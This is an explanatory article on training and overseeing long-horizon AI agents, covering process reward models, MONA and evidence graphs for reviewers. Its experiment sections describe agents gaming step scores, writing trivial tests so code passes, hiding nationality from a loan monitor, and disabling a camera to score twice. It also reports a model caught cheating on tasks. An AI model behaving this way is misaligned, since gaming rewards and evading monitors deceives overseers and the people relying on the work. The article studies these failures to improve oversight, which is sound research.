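| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with promise and progress (AgentPRM) | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gain is large on two tasks and negligible on the third. Each test had 100 problems or fewer, so a difference of about a point isn't meaningful. The tasks are also short, with a limit of 6 exchanges on WebShop and 20 on the other two.

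### Hindsight and later methods

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the hindsight ratio to language-model agents in a method called HCAPO. After a run, the agent's own model scores how likely each action is, given a prompt that includes the successful ending. The probability before the outcome is known is hard to compute, so HCAPO substitutes the average of these scores across the run. The scoring takes only 8.3% of training time because the model doesn't generate any new text.

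Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, get their scores more directly. They give a general-purpose model the log of a run and ask whether each step made progress towards completing the task. The model is a commercial product that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and they use it without further training. Their method, DM-PRM, adds the scores to training as in the formula above.

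Both teams tested their methods on WebShop and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. The baselines were ordinary GRPO and GiGPO, an earlier method that compares the actions different attempts took from the same situation. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| New method and agent | Task | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
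| HCAPO, Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO, Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| DM-PRM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 66.3 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| DM-PRM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 59.1 | 66.1 | 72.2 |

Training with some form of step credit clearly works better on these tasks than training without it. The evidence that hindsight helps is much weaker, because HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is a point or less and within the variation between training runs. DM-PRM's lead is bigger, and it grew to about six points in ALFWorld rooms the agent had not seen in training.

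HCAPO can't help identify which step caused a run to fail. It multiplies each step's ratio by the run's final reward, which is zero for a failed run, so every step in that run gets the same hindsight credit.

### What happens with linked decisions

Continuation scores should suit linked decisions because the agent carries out the later steps, which can show how the deletion affects the forecast. But the score can only be as good as the judgement of the final result.

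Suppose developers run eight continuations from just before the hospital agent decides what to do with the incomplete records. In six, the agent drops them and reports 500 beds. In the other two, it traces the missing dates and reports 620. If the developers instead run eight continuations from just after the agent drops the records, all eight report 500.

| Final grader | Successes before the deletion | Successes after the deletion | Score of the deletion |
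|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 620 and rejects 500 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | −0.25 |
| Accepts 500 and rejects 620 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.25 |

If the grader is wrong about the answer, a step that should get a penalty gets a reward of the same size. Running a thousand continuations would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. This is a serious problem because overseers most want step scores when they can't judge the result.

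Other methods that start from the final reward have the same weakness. If the developer gives HCAPO the 500-bed report as a successful outcome, deleting the records will look like a sensible step towards it. Comparing attempts doesn't help either, because in the earlier group of four the comparison favoured the deletion. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) refine this comparison in *MileGPO*, but caution that their scores for alternative actions are not causal estimates.

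A scorer that judges each step directly could disagree with the final grader. Fan and colleagues tell their model how the run ended, so a wrong verdict could influence its answers. On ALFWorld, knowing the outcome seems to have had little influence, since actions that changed nothing scored the same in successful and failed runs. However, a general-purpose model may treat such deletions as routine, as the agent does.

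Correct grading doesn't settle every case either. In the earlier insurance example, the referral check ran before the last document arrived, and the company issued a quote that a manager should have reviewed. Suppose the agents only sometimes wait for all the documents. Continuations would show the chance of success falling when the check runs early, even though the check applied the rule correctly to the $210,000 of losses it had. That drop would help someone redesign the workflow, but it wouldn't be evidence of a mistake in the check. Jia and colleagues' assumption fails here because the result is wrong even though every recorded step is right.

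### Steps that merely look good

If a process reward model gives confident explanations higher scores, the agent will learn to write them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better.

To show how an agent can exploit step scores, Fan and colleagues replaced their scoring model with a simple rule that gave a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent soon stopped taking actions that had no effect, but it looked around, checked what it was carrying and examined objects more often, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded on 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for ordinary GRPO and 72.1% with the scoring model. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are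 large.

The agent did not game the scoring model in this way, and idle actions fell from 23% of its steps to 3%. This is encouraging, but the agent was a very small model, and a more capable one might find weaknesses that it didn't.

Searching for high scores can have a similar effect without any training. In Xi and colleagues' experiments with their smallest agent, widening the search from two candidates to eight cut success on WebShop from 19.5% to 8.0% when an outcome reward model scored them. A wider search gives the agent more chances to find an action the scorer overrates. AgentPRM's results kept improving as the search widened, so better scores can reduce the problem, at least over that range.

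An agent can learn a bad habit even from accurate scores if training compares them with the wrong average. Fan and colleagues' shopping agent usually bought the wrong product at first, so its purchases rightly scored lower than its searches. When training compared every step with the average of all steps, the agent learned to search more and buy less. The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches. A hospital agent that handled missing dates badly at first might similarly learn to skip them.

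Researchers disagree about whether step scores are easier or harder to game than final rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls them harder to game and cites a result about potential-based shaping, which scores each step by the change in a fixed measure of progress. An agent that moves from 0.50 to 0.75 and back gains 0.25 and then loses it, so going in circles adds nothing to the total. These scores don't change which strategy is best for the final reward.

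This guarantee holds only if the method rewards changes in the measure, and many methods simply add up scores. It also preserves the final reward whether or not that reward is right, so if the grader rewards an answer of 500 beds, the best strategy will still be to report 500.

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method without the guarantee. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of how the run is going. The assessment helps it choose the action, and also earns +0.1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative. In a run of 150 steps, an agent that always gave a positive assessment would earn 15 points for doing so, compared with 1 point for completing the task. The researchers introduce these rewards only after 40 rounds of training and phase them out by round 80, so that the agent finishes training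 on the real result alone.

With Qwen3-4B, success on WebShop rose from 71.9% with ordinary GRPO to 77.3% when the agent wrote assessments without a reward for them, and to 78.1% with the reward. Most of the gain on WebShop therefore came from the assessments themselves. On ALFWorld, the assessments added 4.7 points and the reward another 5.5. The weakness for oversight is that an agent that sees nothing wrong with the deletion will rate that step highly.

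As another safeguard, *TRCA* gives an extra reward only the first time an agent meets a condition, such as finding the right object. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with programs that check whether each step's output has the declared form. Persuasive wording doesn't affect these checks, but the hospital's cleaned file would still pass, because a file of 9,200 valid records has the same form as one of 10,000. Developers can also stop rewarding a step for its later results, which removes the incentive to set up a result that fools the final grader.

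### Better agents or better oversight

Nearly all the gains reported here are in task success. They show that step scores help agents learn household chores and shopping in simulations where a program checks whether the agent succeeded. An agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for reviewers to find. HCAPO's shopping agent also averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, so there was less to read. But none of these experiments measured whether step scores helped people judge trajectories more accurately.

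Jia and colleagues tested whether their model could locate errors, but only in maths. Uesato and colleagues measured mistakes in reasoning separately from wrong answers. A reviewer needs that distinction when a plausible figure depends on a mistaken deletion. A useful experiment for agents would plant an early fault that the final grader misses and test whether it can be detected from the step scores.

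An overseer could also use the scores to raise an alarm whenever a step looks wrong. As in the question tree, even rare false alarms add up. If 1% of sound steps trigger one, and the alarms are independent, the share of faultless 150-step runs with at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

If 10 of 100 runs are faulty and the scorer catches the faulty step 80% of the time, it will flag about 70 of the 90 sound runs and nearly all of the faulty ones, some of them only because of a false alarm on a sound step. Only about 12% of the flagged runs will be faulty, compared with 10% of all runs, so a flag is almost no help in telling faulty runs from sound ones. To flag no more than 5% of sound runs, the scorer could raise false alarms on no more than about one in 2,900 sound steps.

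Multiplying step scores can give a long run a low score even when every step is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a whole solution as the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. A sound run of 150 steps, each rated 99% likely to be correct, would score only 22%.

In practice, false alarms probably cluster, as errors do, because one unusual but harmless habit may set off many of them. Fewer faultless runs would then raise an alarm than if alarms were independent, but an overseer would have to use runs known to be sound to measure how many. Even with independent alarms, a faultless run has only 1.5 on average, and checking one or two flagged steps takes much less time than reading all 150. This check would find the hospital's error only if the deletion was flagged.

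## Approving steps without rewarding their later results

Most methods add step scores to the final reward, so an agent can still learn to take a poorly scored step if it leads to a result that the final grader rates highly. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps so that an agent can learn steps that only help later. An agent can learn in the same way to set up a result that earns a high reward without being good.

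### Reward hacks that take several steps

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls it multi-step when at least two steps were needed to earn the reward and none was enough alone. For example, an agent that sets itself an easy test and then passes it needs two steps, while a chatbot that flatters its user needs only one.

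Hacks of the second kind are harder to detect because each step can look harmless. Early steps can also weaken the checks on later ones, and a long run can take an agent into situations where reviewers no longer know what good work looks like.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. The rules of Go settle who has won, so people can trust a winning strategy they don't understand. With a fallible grader, a high reward for a baffling plan may mean the plan is excellent or the grader is wrong, and reviewers may be unable to tell which.

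### The earlier case for supervising processes

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise how a system works and not only what it achieves. People often trust a plan before they have seen any results. For example, engineers had not watched many similar telescopes succeed, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan.

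They gave two reasons for training AI this way. For long-range forecasts, policy decisions and much research, the outcome arrives too late to train on, if it arrives at all. And a capable enough system trained on a measure of outcomes will eventually exploit the difference between results that seem good and results that are good. An AI business adviser trained on outcomes would learn from the returns on its past decisions. Under their alternative, it would learn to make decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has examined each one thoroughly with AI tools.

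Stuhlmüller and Byun expected this approach to face constant pressure, because training a whole system on any single measure can nearly always improve that measure. Image recognition and language processing both started with structured systems and moved to training on end results. A commenter on Ought's post suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome more accurately. That is reasonable when someone can observe the outcome in time, but the hospital can't.

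### What MONA changes

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because a step earns nothing for what happens after it, but a reviewer's approval depends on a forecast of how useful the step will be. Steven Byrnes had described essentially the same idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, where he presented it as a modest aid to safety and not a complete solution.

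For each step, ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected value of:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

MONA favours the action with the highest value of:

r₀ + A

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and n is the number of steps left. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its value. "Expected" means averaged over the ways the run might continue. The approval, A, is the reviewer's forecast of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The reviewer makes it without seeing the step's later results.

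Developers need to change very little to use this method. They collect complete runs as usual, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply an ordinary training algorithm to those steps.

The agent can still act with the future in mind, because it can learn any step that the reviewer expects to lead to good results later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would learn the best strategy if the approval equalled the true future value of each step under that strategy. If the approval instead equalled the value of letting an expert take over after the step, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. Both results assume accurate forecasts, which real reviewers may not be able to give.

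The MONA paper also proves that an ordinary agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward in the run, while a MONA agent can gain only by influencing its step's immediate result, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to make the reviewer think well of a bad step.

In a blog post about the *MONA* paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish this method from process feedback that still passes the final reward back to earlier steps. Such feedback trains the agent to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, so it offers little protection if the final grader is flawed.

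### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which they expected ordinary training to produce a multi-step hack. In the main experiments, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the programming setting, the agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the agent earned a lower training reward, but its code did much better on separate tests that were hidden from it.

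In the loan setting, the agent summarised an invented application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. With a reward of +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to that limit. The ordinary agent scored far above it because its summaries conveyed nationality in ways the monitor almost never caught. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

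In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and conveyed it indirectly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, so removing a monitor's penalty may not be enough to make an agent's reasoning visible.

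In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. The ordinary agent learned to interfere with the camera and score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

| Setting | Ordinary training learned | MONA learned | Cost in measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then code | Trivial tests and code that only passed those | Broader tests and better code | Lower score on the agent's own tests |
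| Loan decisions | To use nationality covertly | To decide without nationality | About 70% right instead of nearly all |
| Boxes and camera | To evade the camera and score twice | To push in one box | Reward for one box instead of two |

MONA lowered the measured reward in all three settings, but all of the lost reward was reward the designers didn't want the agent to earn. These settings therefore can't show how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary work, where the extra reward might come from doing the task better. Readers of the blog post asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers said they wanted such tests too, but had struggled to get multi-step training to work on more realistic tasks and had since moved to other projects.

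In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in auctions. Ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers expected, so the experiment could not test whether MONA would prevent it.

In an interview with Lindner on the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since those were correct and should have earned full marks. Lindner thought the grading model probably gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although it was told to grade only correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner added that both methods used the same grader, so its scoring can't explain the difference between them. That is a fair reply, but Filan's point still limits the result, because MONA only removed the pressure to write trivial tests, and the pressure to write good ones probably came from the grader's unplanned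 bonus for thoroughness. If a reviewer rates two actions equally, MONA gives the agent no incentive to change its initial behavior.

An experiment in the grid helps rule out another explanation, that MONA agents never discover the hack. The researchers started training with an agent that always evaded the camera, and it stopped doing so under MONA.

### Where the approval comes from

The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. Reviewers may read the agent's explanation, consult other models or commission weeks of research, as long as they judge the step by what it seems likely to do. Shah would also let reviewers see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, to prevent careless mistakes.

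Farquhar and colleagues tested removing this rule in the loan setting. They had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used that decision's reward as the approval. The hack came back because the agent learned to write summaries that led the fixed model to use nationality without mentioning it. The continuation scores used to train many process reward models have the same defect.

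Relying on a better forecaster can also bring the problem back. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary conveys nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval without telling the overseer why. The approval would then accurately forecast the reward but be a poor measure of whether the step was acceptable.

Imperfect approval can still be useful. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the grid, the agent had to learn from rewards further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a setting that avoided the hack. They didn't test systematic errors, such as always approving the deletion of incomplete records.

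Most developers would have to train a model to predict approval. Heath (2026) tried this in the grid in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first confirmed the original contrast using the DeepMind team's released data, without repeating the full training. Ordinary training ended with the hack in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with perfect approval ended with the hack in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

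Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple models, one predicting the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of a hack, and used the difference as the reward. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly in single runs. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack, so his result is very weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

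### The hospital agent under MONA

Suppose the agent must choose in session 1 between dropping the incomplete records and tracing the dates, and the reviewer scores both options at that point. Neither option earns an immediate reward, later rewards count in full, and the final grader gives 1 to the forecast it ranks higher and 0 to the other. A reviewer who foresees the effect on the average scores dropping the records 0.2 and tracing the dates 0.9. A reviewer who thinks the deletion is routine scores dropping the records 0.8 and tracing the dates 0.5, because tracing takes longer. In the table, ordinary training uses the same approval scores but adds the final reward.

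| Reviewer | Final grader accepts | Ordinary: drop / trace | MONA: drop / trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the effect | 500 beds | 1.2 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.9 |
| Foresees the effect | 620 beds | 0.2 / 1.9 | 0.2 / 0.9 |
| Considers it routine | 500 beds | 1.8 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| Considers it routine | 620 beds | 0.8 / 1.5 | 0.8 / 0.5 |

MONA helps in the first row, where the final grader's mistake would override a reviewer who was right. It hurts in the last row, where a correct final grader would have taught the agent to trace the dates despite the reviewer. In the other two rows, both methods teach the agent the same choice. So MONA makes sense when people trust their forecasts about single steps more than their judgement of the finished work. That condition probably doesn't hold for the hospital, because the deletion looks routine.

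MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking in the last session. If the grader finds 620 beds oddly high, an agent that has correctly calculated 620 can still get a higher reward for that step by reporting 500. A reviewer can easily catch this by comparing the report with the calculation.

### Plans the reviewer fails to recognise

The main objection to MONA is that an agent can't learn a good plan if its reviewer doesn't see the point of the steps. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and say that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with their method. They think this limitation is worth accepting for future systems far more capable than people. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. That advice may need reconsidering now that METR has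 caught models such as GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks, although it isn't clear that MONA would have prevented that cheating.

The loss may be smaller than Move 37 suggests, because a reviewer only has to recognise a good step, not think of it. The agent can also explain its plan, though this gives it another chance to persuade the reviewer. One reader of the blog post asked whether the reviewing model might as well choose the actions itself. The researchers replied that training improved both language-model agents at the real task beyond their starting ability. Some of that improvement came from other feedback, such as running the code, so it doesn't show how much an agent would improve from approval alone.

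Better forecasts would let the agent learn more good plans. Decomposition or debate could help by making the hospital's reviewer think about the missing patients before approving the deletion. The researchers regard such methods as complementary to MONA, since they widen the range of plans that people can judge, while MONA removes the agent's incentive to pursue plans outside that range.

Another commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post sketched how debate might work for long chains of reasoning. Two models argue over which of two next steps is better, a human reviewer decides, and a judge model learns to predict those decisions. The reviewer should penalize a step they can't follow, even if it is correct, and prefer several smaller steps to the same conclusion. This would let the agent learn some plans that are initially too hard for the reviewer, provided it can break them into steps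 the reviewer understands. It might still be unable to learn a plan like Move 37. No experiment has yet tested MONA with approval from debate or decomposition in these settings.

Better-informed reviewers can still be fooled. Filan raised Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a reviewer who forecasts the value of a step is imagining an outcome, and that an agent can learn to exploit what people imagine. Someone reading the first paragraph of a book might picture a bestseller and approve it, without realising that the finished book will be propaganda. The agent would then learn the first step of a long plan without being rewarded for any later result.

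Lindner answered a similar worry by arguing that the early steps of a hack usually look strange, so a reviewer will tend to rate them below a sensible alternative even without knowing what is wrong. That seems right in the camera case, because pushing a box in front of the camera has no obvious purpose. The argument is much less convincing in the hospital case, where the harmful step is also the conventional one.

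MONA only stops training from rewarding multi-step hacks for their later results, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it rules such hacks out. An agent might still find one by chance if every step looks good to the reviewer, or it might have picked up goals of its own that lead it to plan ahead.

### How long a step may be

The protection MONA gives depends on what counts as a step. If developers treat all four hospital sessions as one step, the agent can drop the records and report 500 beds within that step, and the final grader will reward the whole sequence, just as it would under ordinary outcome feedback.

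Developers can also keep the steps short but let each one earn some later rewards. If h is the number of steps whose rewards count, training favours the action with the highest expected value of:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + A

The reviewer now forecasts the value of the agent's position after those h steps. This is MONA when h = 1 and ordinary training when h covers the whole run. In the grid, increasing h tended to make the agent better at the task, and then led it to evade the camera.

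With one step per session, the reward for the deletion directly includes the final reward only at h = 4. At smaller values of h, the final reward can still have an indirect influence. At h = 2, the reward for session 3 includes part of the reward for session 4, so the final grader shapes what the agent does in session 3. That affects the reward session 2 receives from session 3. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less dangerous than direct optimisation, but say its effects are hard to predict.

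In versions of the grid where blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, a larger h was still safe. A developer could in principle set h just below the length of the shortest hack, but in practice nobody knows that length in advance, so the paper recommends a cautious guess. It also recommends making each step small enough that reviewers can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it.

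Very short steps also have drawbacks. An average trajectory in *LongRCA Bench* has 156 steps, so at two minutes each a reviewer would need more than five hours to approve them all. Shah suggests letting an agent that uses a computer take perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions per step. Short steps can also separate linked decisions that a reviewer needs to see together. A reviewer who sees only the line of code that drops 800 records has little basis for predicting its effect. If the step also includes the agent's plan to calculate an average stay from the remaining records, the reviewer is more likely to ask whether those patients are typical.

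## Directing reviewers to the decisions that matter

A reviewer who checks every step of a long trajectory will spend most of their time on steps that don't matter. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as allocating attention instead of issuing commands.

One way to direct reviewers' attention is to have a program gather the evidence from a trajectory and group it by activity. A model, the selector, then picks out the choices with serious consequences and shows the reviewer the original records behind each one, so that the reviewer can decide what to do. The reviewer reads a page instead of a log, but may never see a decision that the selector left out.

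### How an evidence graph works

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a system of this kind called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). One of their examples of a choice that deserves a user's attention is dropping incomplete records, because it can change which population an analysis describes. EBG processes a trajectory in four stages:

1. A program cuts the record into units of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is a unit, and so is each tool call together with its result. Every unit keeps its original text and its place in the trajectory.
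2. The program groups the units that belong to one activity, separating what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported.
3. It groups the activities by task. It links two tasks if one follows the other or explicitly cites it.
4. The selector reads the grouped record and names the decision that the user most needs to confirm, citing one or two units as evidence.

The first three stages follow fixed rules and use no model, so the selector works from original text. This avoids the problem in the earlier insurance case, where a series of summaries dropped facts the underwriter needed.

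EBG treats a code repository similarly. It groups lines of code by the condition that triggers them, the operation they perform and the result, and links functions that call each other or pass data between them. It also ranks the files by how closely they match the task's written requirements, and the selector chooses which ones to open.

### The three test sets

To test selectors, Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, which has three sets of 100 software-engineering examples.

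In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted about five requirements from a detailed task document and left the working repository unchanged. The selector has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentions, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions that can reverse a ranking of models. The deleted text gives the correct answer, but someone still has to find the code that implements it. A model searched for this code in two independent ways, and human reviewers chose one of the results or rewrote them. They kept one of the model's versions for 322 of the 484 requirements.

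In SilentSwap, the document is complete but the code is wrong. Models changed five documented behaviours in each repository, for example by replacing exact matching with a looser test of similar meaning. After each change, the existing tests had to pass and a new test of the changed behaviour had to fail. The researchers also ran each new test with the other four changes present, to confirm that it failed only because of its own change. SilentSwap's answers are the most trustworthy of the three sets, because a program verified every change.

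FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The researchers cut the record just before the objection, and the selector has to name the decision the user was about to object to. A model drafted each answer and people revised it, keeping the model's choice of evidence in 64 of 100 sessions. A second reviewer independently checked the answers in each set and agreed with the first on 92% to 94% of them.

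FeedbackTrace is the closest of the three to reviewing an agent's trajectory, but it includes only decisions that a user noticed. If a hospital had accepted the forecast without comment, the deletion could not have been included. The researchers also kept only sessions with a single decision worth raising, so the selector never had to rank several decisions.

### What the scores measure

All nine metrics run from 0 to 1.

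| Test set | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Semantic F1 | How well the findings match the deleted requirements, counting both omissions and wrong findings |
| SpecGAP | Question quality | Whether the selector's questions would settle the requirements it found |
| SpecGAP | Localization F1 | Whether it cites the right code |
| SilentSwap | Localization score | How far the cited lines overlap with the changed lines |
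| SilentSwap | Localization correctness (LC) | 1 for locating all five changes, 0.5 for three or four, otherwise 0 |
| SilentSwap | Change correctness | 1 for explaining all five changes, 0.5 for four, otherwise 0 |
| FeedbackTrace | Verification point alignment (VPA) | 1 for the same decision, effect and question to the user, 0.5 for a partial match, otherwise 0 |
| FeedbackTrace | Evidence support score | Whether the cited evidence establishes the facts about the decision |
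| FeedbackTrace | Evidence hit rate | Share of sessions in which the selector cites at least one of the correct units |

A program computes Localization F1, the localization score and the evidence hit rate. Two model judges score each answer on the other six metrics, and the researchers average their scores.

The next table compares selectors that used the ordinary files or session record with the same selectors using EBG.

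| Selector | Semantic F1 | LC | VPA | Evidence hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.428 → 0.570 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.413 → 0.540 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.540 → 0.580 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.188 → 0.258 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.480 → 0.600 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.510 → 0.558 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
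| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.510 → 0.605 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.510 → 0.570 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.185 → 0.230 | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.340 → 0.370 |

EBG helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more on altered repositories than on real sessions. On the real sessions, its VPA rose by 0.013, or about one more correct answer over 100 sessions. Its LC rose by more, 0.142, but that figure depends heavily on the judge, since the rise was 0.055 under one model judge and 0.230 under the other. On the altered repositories, the localization score, which needs no judge, rose from 0.464 to 0.671, so EBG helped the model find the altered code.

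Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 gained more on real sessions, but no selector in the table scored much above 0.5 there. The researchers ran all the selectors with reasoning turned off or set low, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

### Finding the evidence and seeing why it matters

Sun and colleagues checked whether three of the selectors had the relevant evidence when they failed. On the two repository sets, the selector already had the relevant code in roughly 70% to 80% of failures. On FeedbackTrace, it had the relevant events every time, partly because it is given the whole session. In most failures, then, the selector has the evidence but misinterprets it, so better ways of gathering evidence can fix only a minority of them.

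Evidence is still harder to find in longer sessions. For the same three selectors using the ordinary record, the average evidence hit rate fell from 0.667 on the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 on the longest third. EBG raised the rate by 0.108 in the longest group. Half the sessions in that group had fewer than about 86,000 tokens, much shorter than the average coding log in *TRAIL*.

False alarms also use up the reviewer's time. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that warranted a question to the user with 50 that didn't. With EBG, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second, while GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%. If only 10 sessions in 100 warranted a question, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20, including five of the 10 that did. GPT-5.6 Luna would flag about 85, including nine of the 10. It would therefore spare the reviewer very little work.

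Sun and colleagues also added EBG to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks with and without it. In one task, the agent could add 80 training examples, eight of which came from the validation data. Without EBG, it reported that the extra examples had raised its score from 86 to 90 out of 120. With EBG, it traced the eight examples, told the user and kept the original version. In another task, the agent had to choose between a setting with higher accuracy and one with higher recall (the share of true cases it finds). It chose accuracy without EBG and explained the choice afterwards, but with EBG it asked the user before choosing.

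These cases show how the method is supposed to work, but each comparison is a single pair of runs. The researchers also gave the agent checklists of what to look for, so the checklists may have contributed as much to the improvement as the graph did. None of the experiments measured whether people made better decisions with EBG.

### Does assistance make reviewers more accurate?

The 2022 experiments in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* tested people on specialist exam questions or on questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. The reading test is a reasonable proxy for reviewing a long log in little time.

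| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Best result for the model alone | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On the reading test, participants often asked the model for a quotation and then checked it against the story. This worked well, but on the exam questions they had less to check against and sometimes accepted confident false claims. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The results cover four people per test, because the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group.

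In other early work, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT to do the same for code. These models can help people notice flaws they would have missed, but they also report flaws that don't exist.

A false criticism takes up a reviewer's time even if they eventually reject it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk on OpenAI's automated code review, argues that a comment is worth making only if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the effort of checking it plus the harm done if it is wrong. Asking GPT-5 for every possible problem catches more real ones but adds many false ones, while asking only for serious bugs reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. Suppose a critic lists 20 possible faults in the hospital run, of which only the deletion is real, and each takes 15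 minutes to check. The reviewer needs five hours to check them all. A list of three would take 45 minutes but might leave out the deletion.

Checking a review comment can be hard even for the person who wrote the code. Trębacz describes dismissing comments and discovering, after an hour's work, that they were right. Trębacz also warns that developers have begun to treat the reviewing model's approval as proof that code is safe. At OpenAI, the same model writes and reviews code, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

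Academic peer review has the same problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, treat missed weaknesses and unsupported criticisms as separate risks. They find that nearly all the concerns in a review written to catch as much as possible are neither confirmed nor refuted. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey about AI-written reviews at a large AI conference, in which 46.6% of committee members thought the AI review found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it missed points a person would have caught. The survey measured opinions rather than errors, but the results suggest that models and people notice different things.

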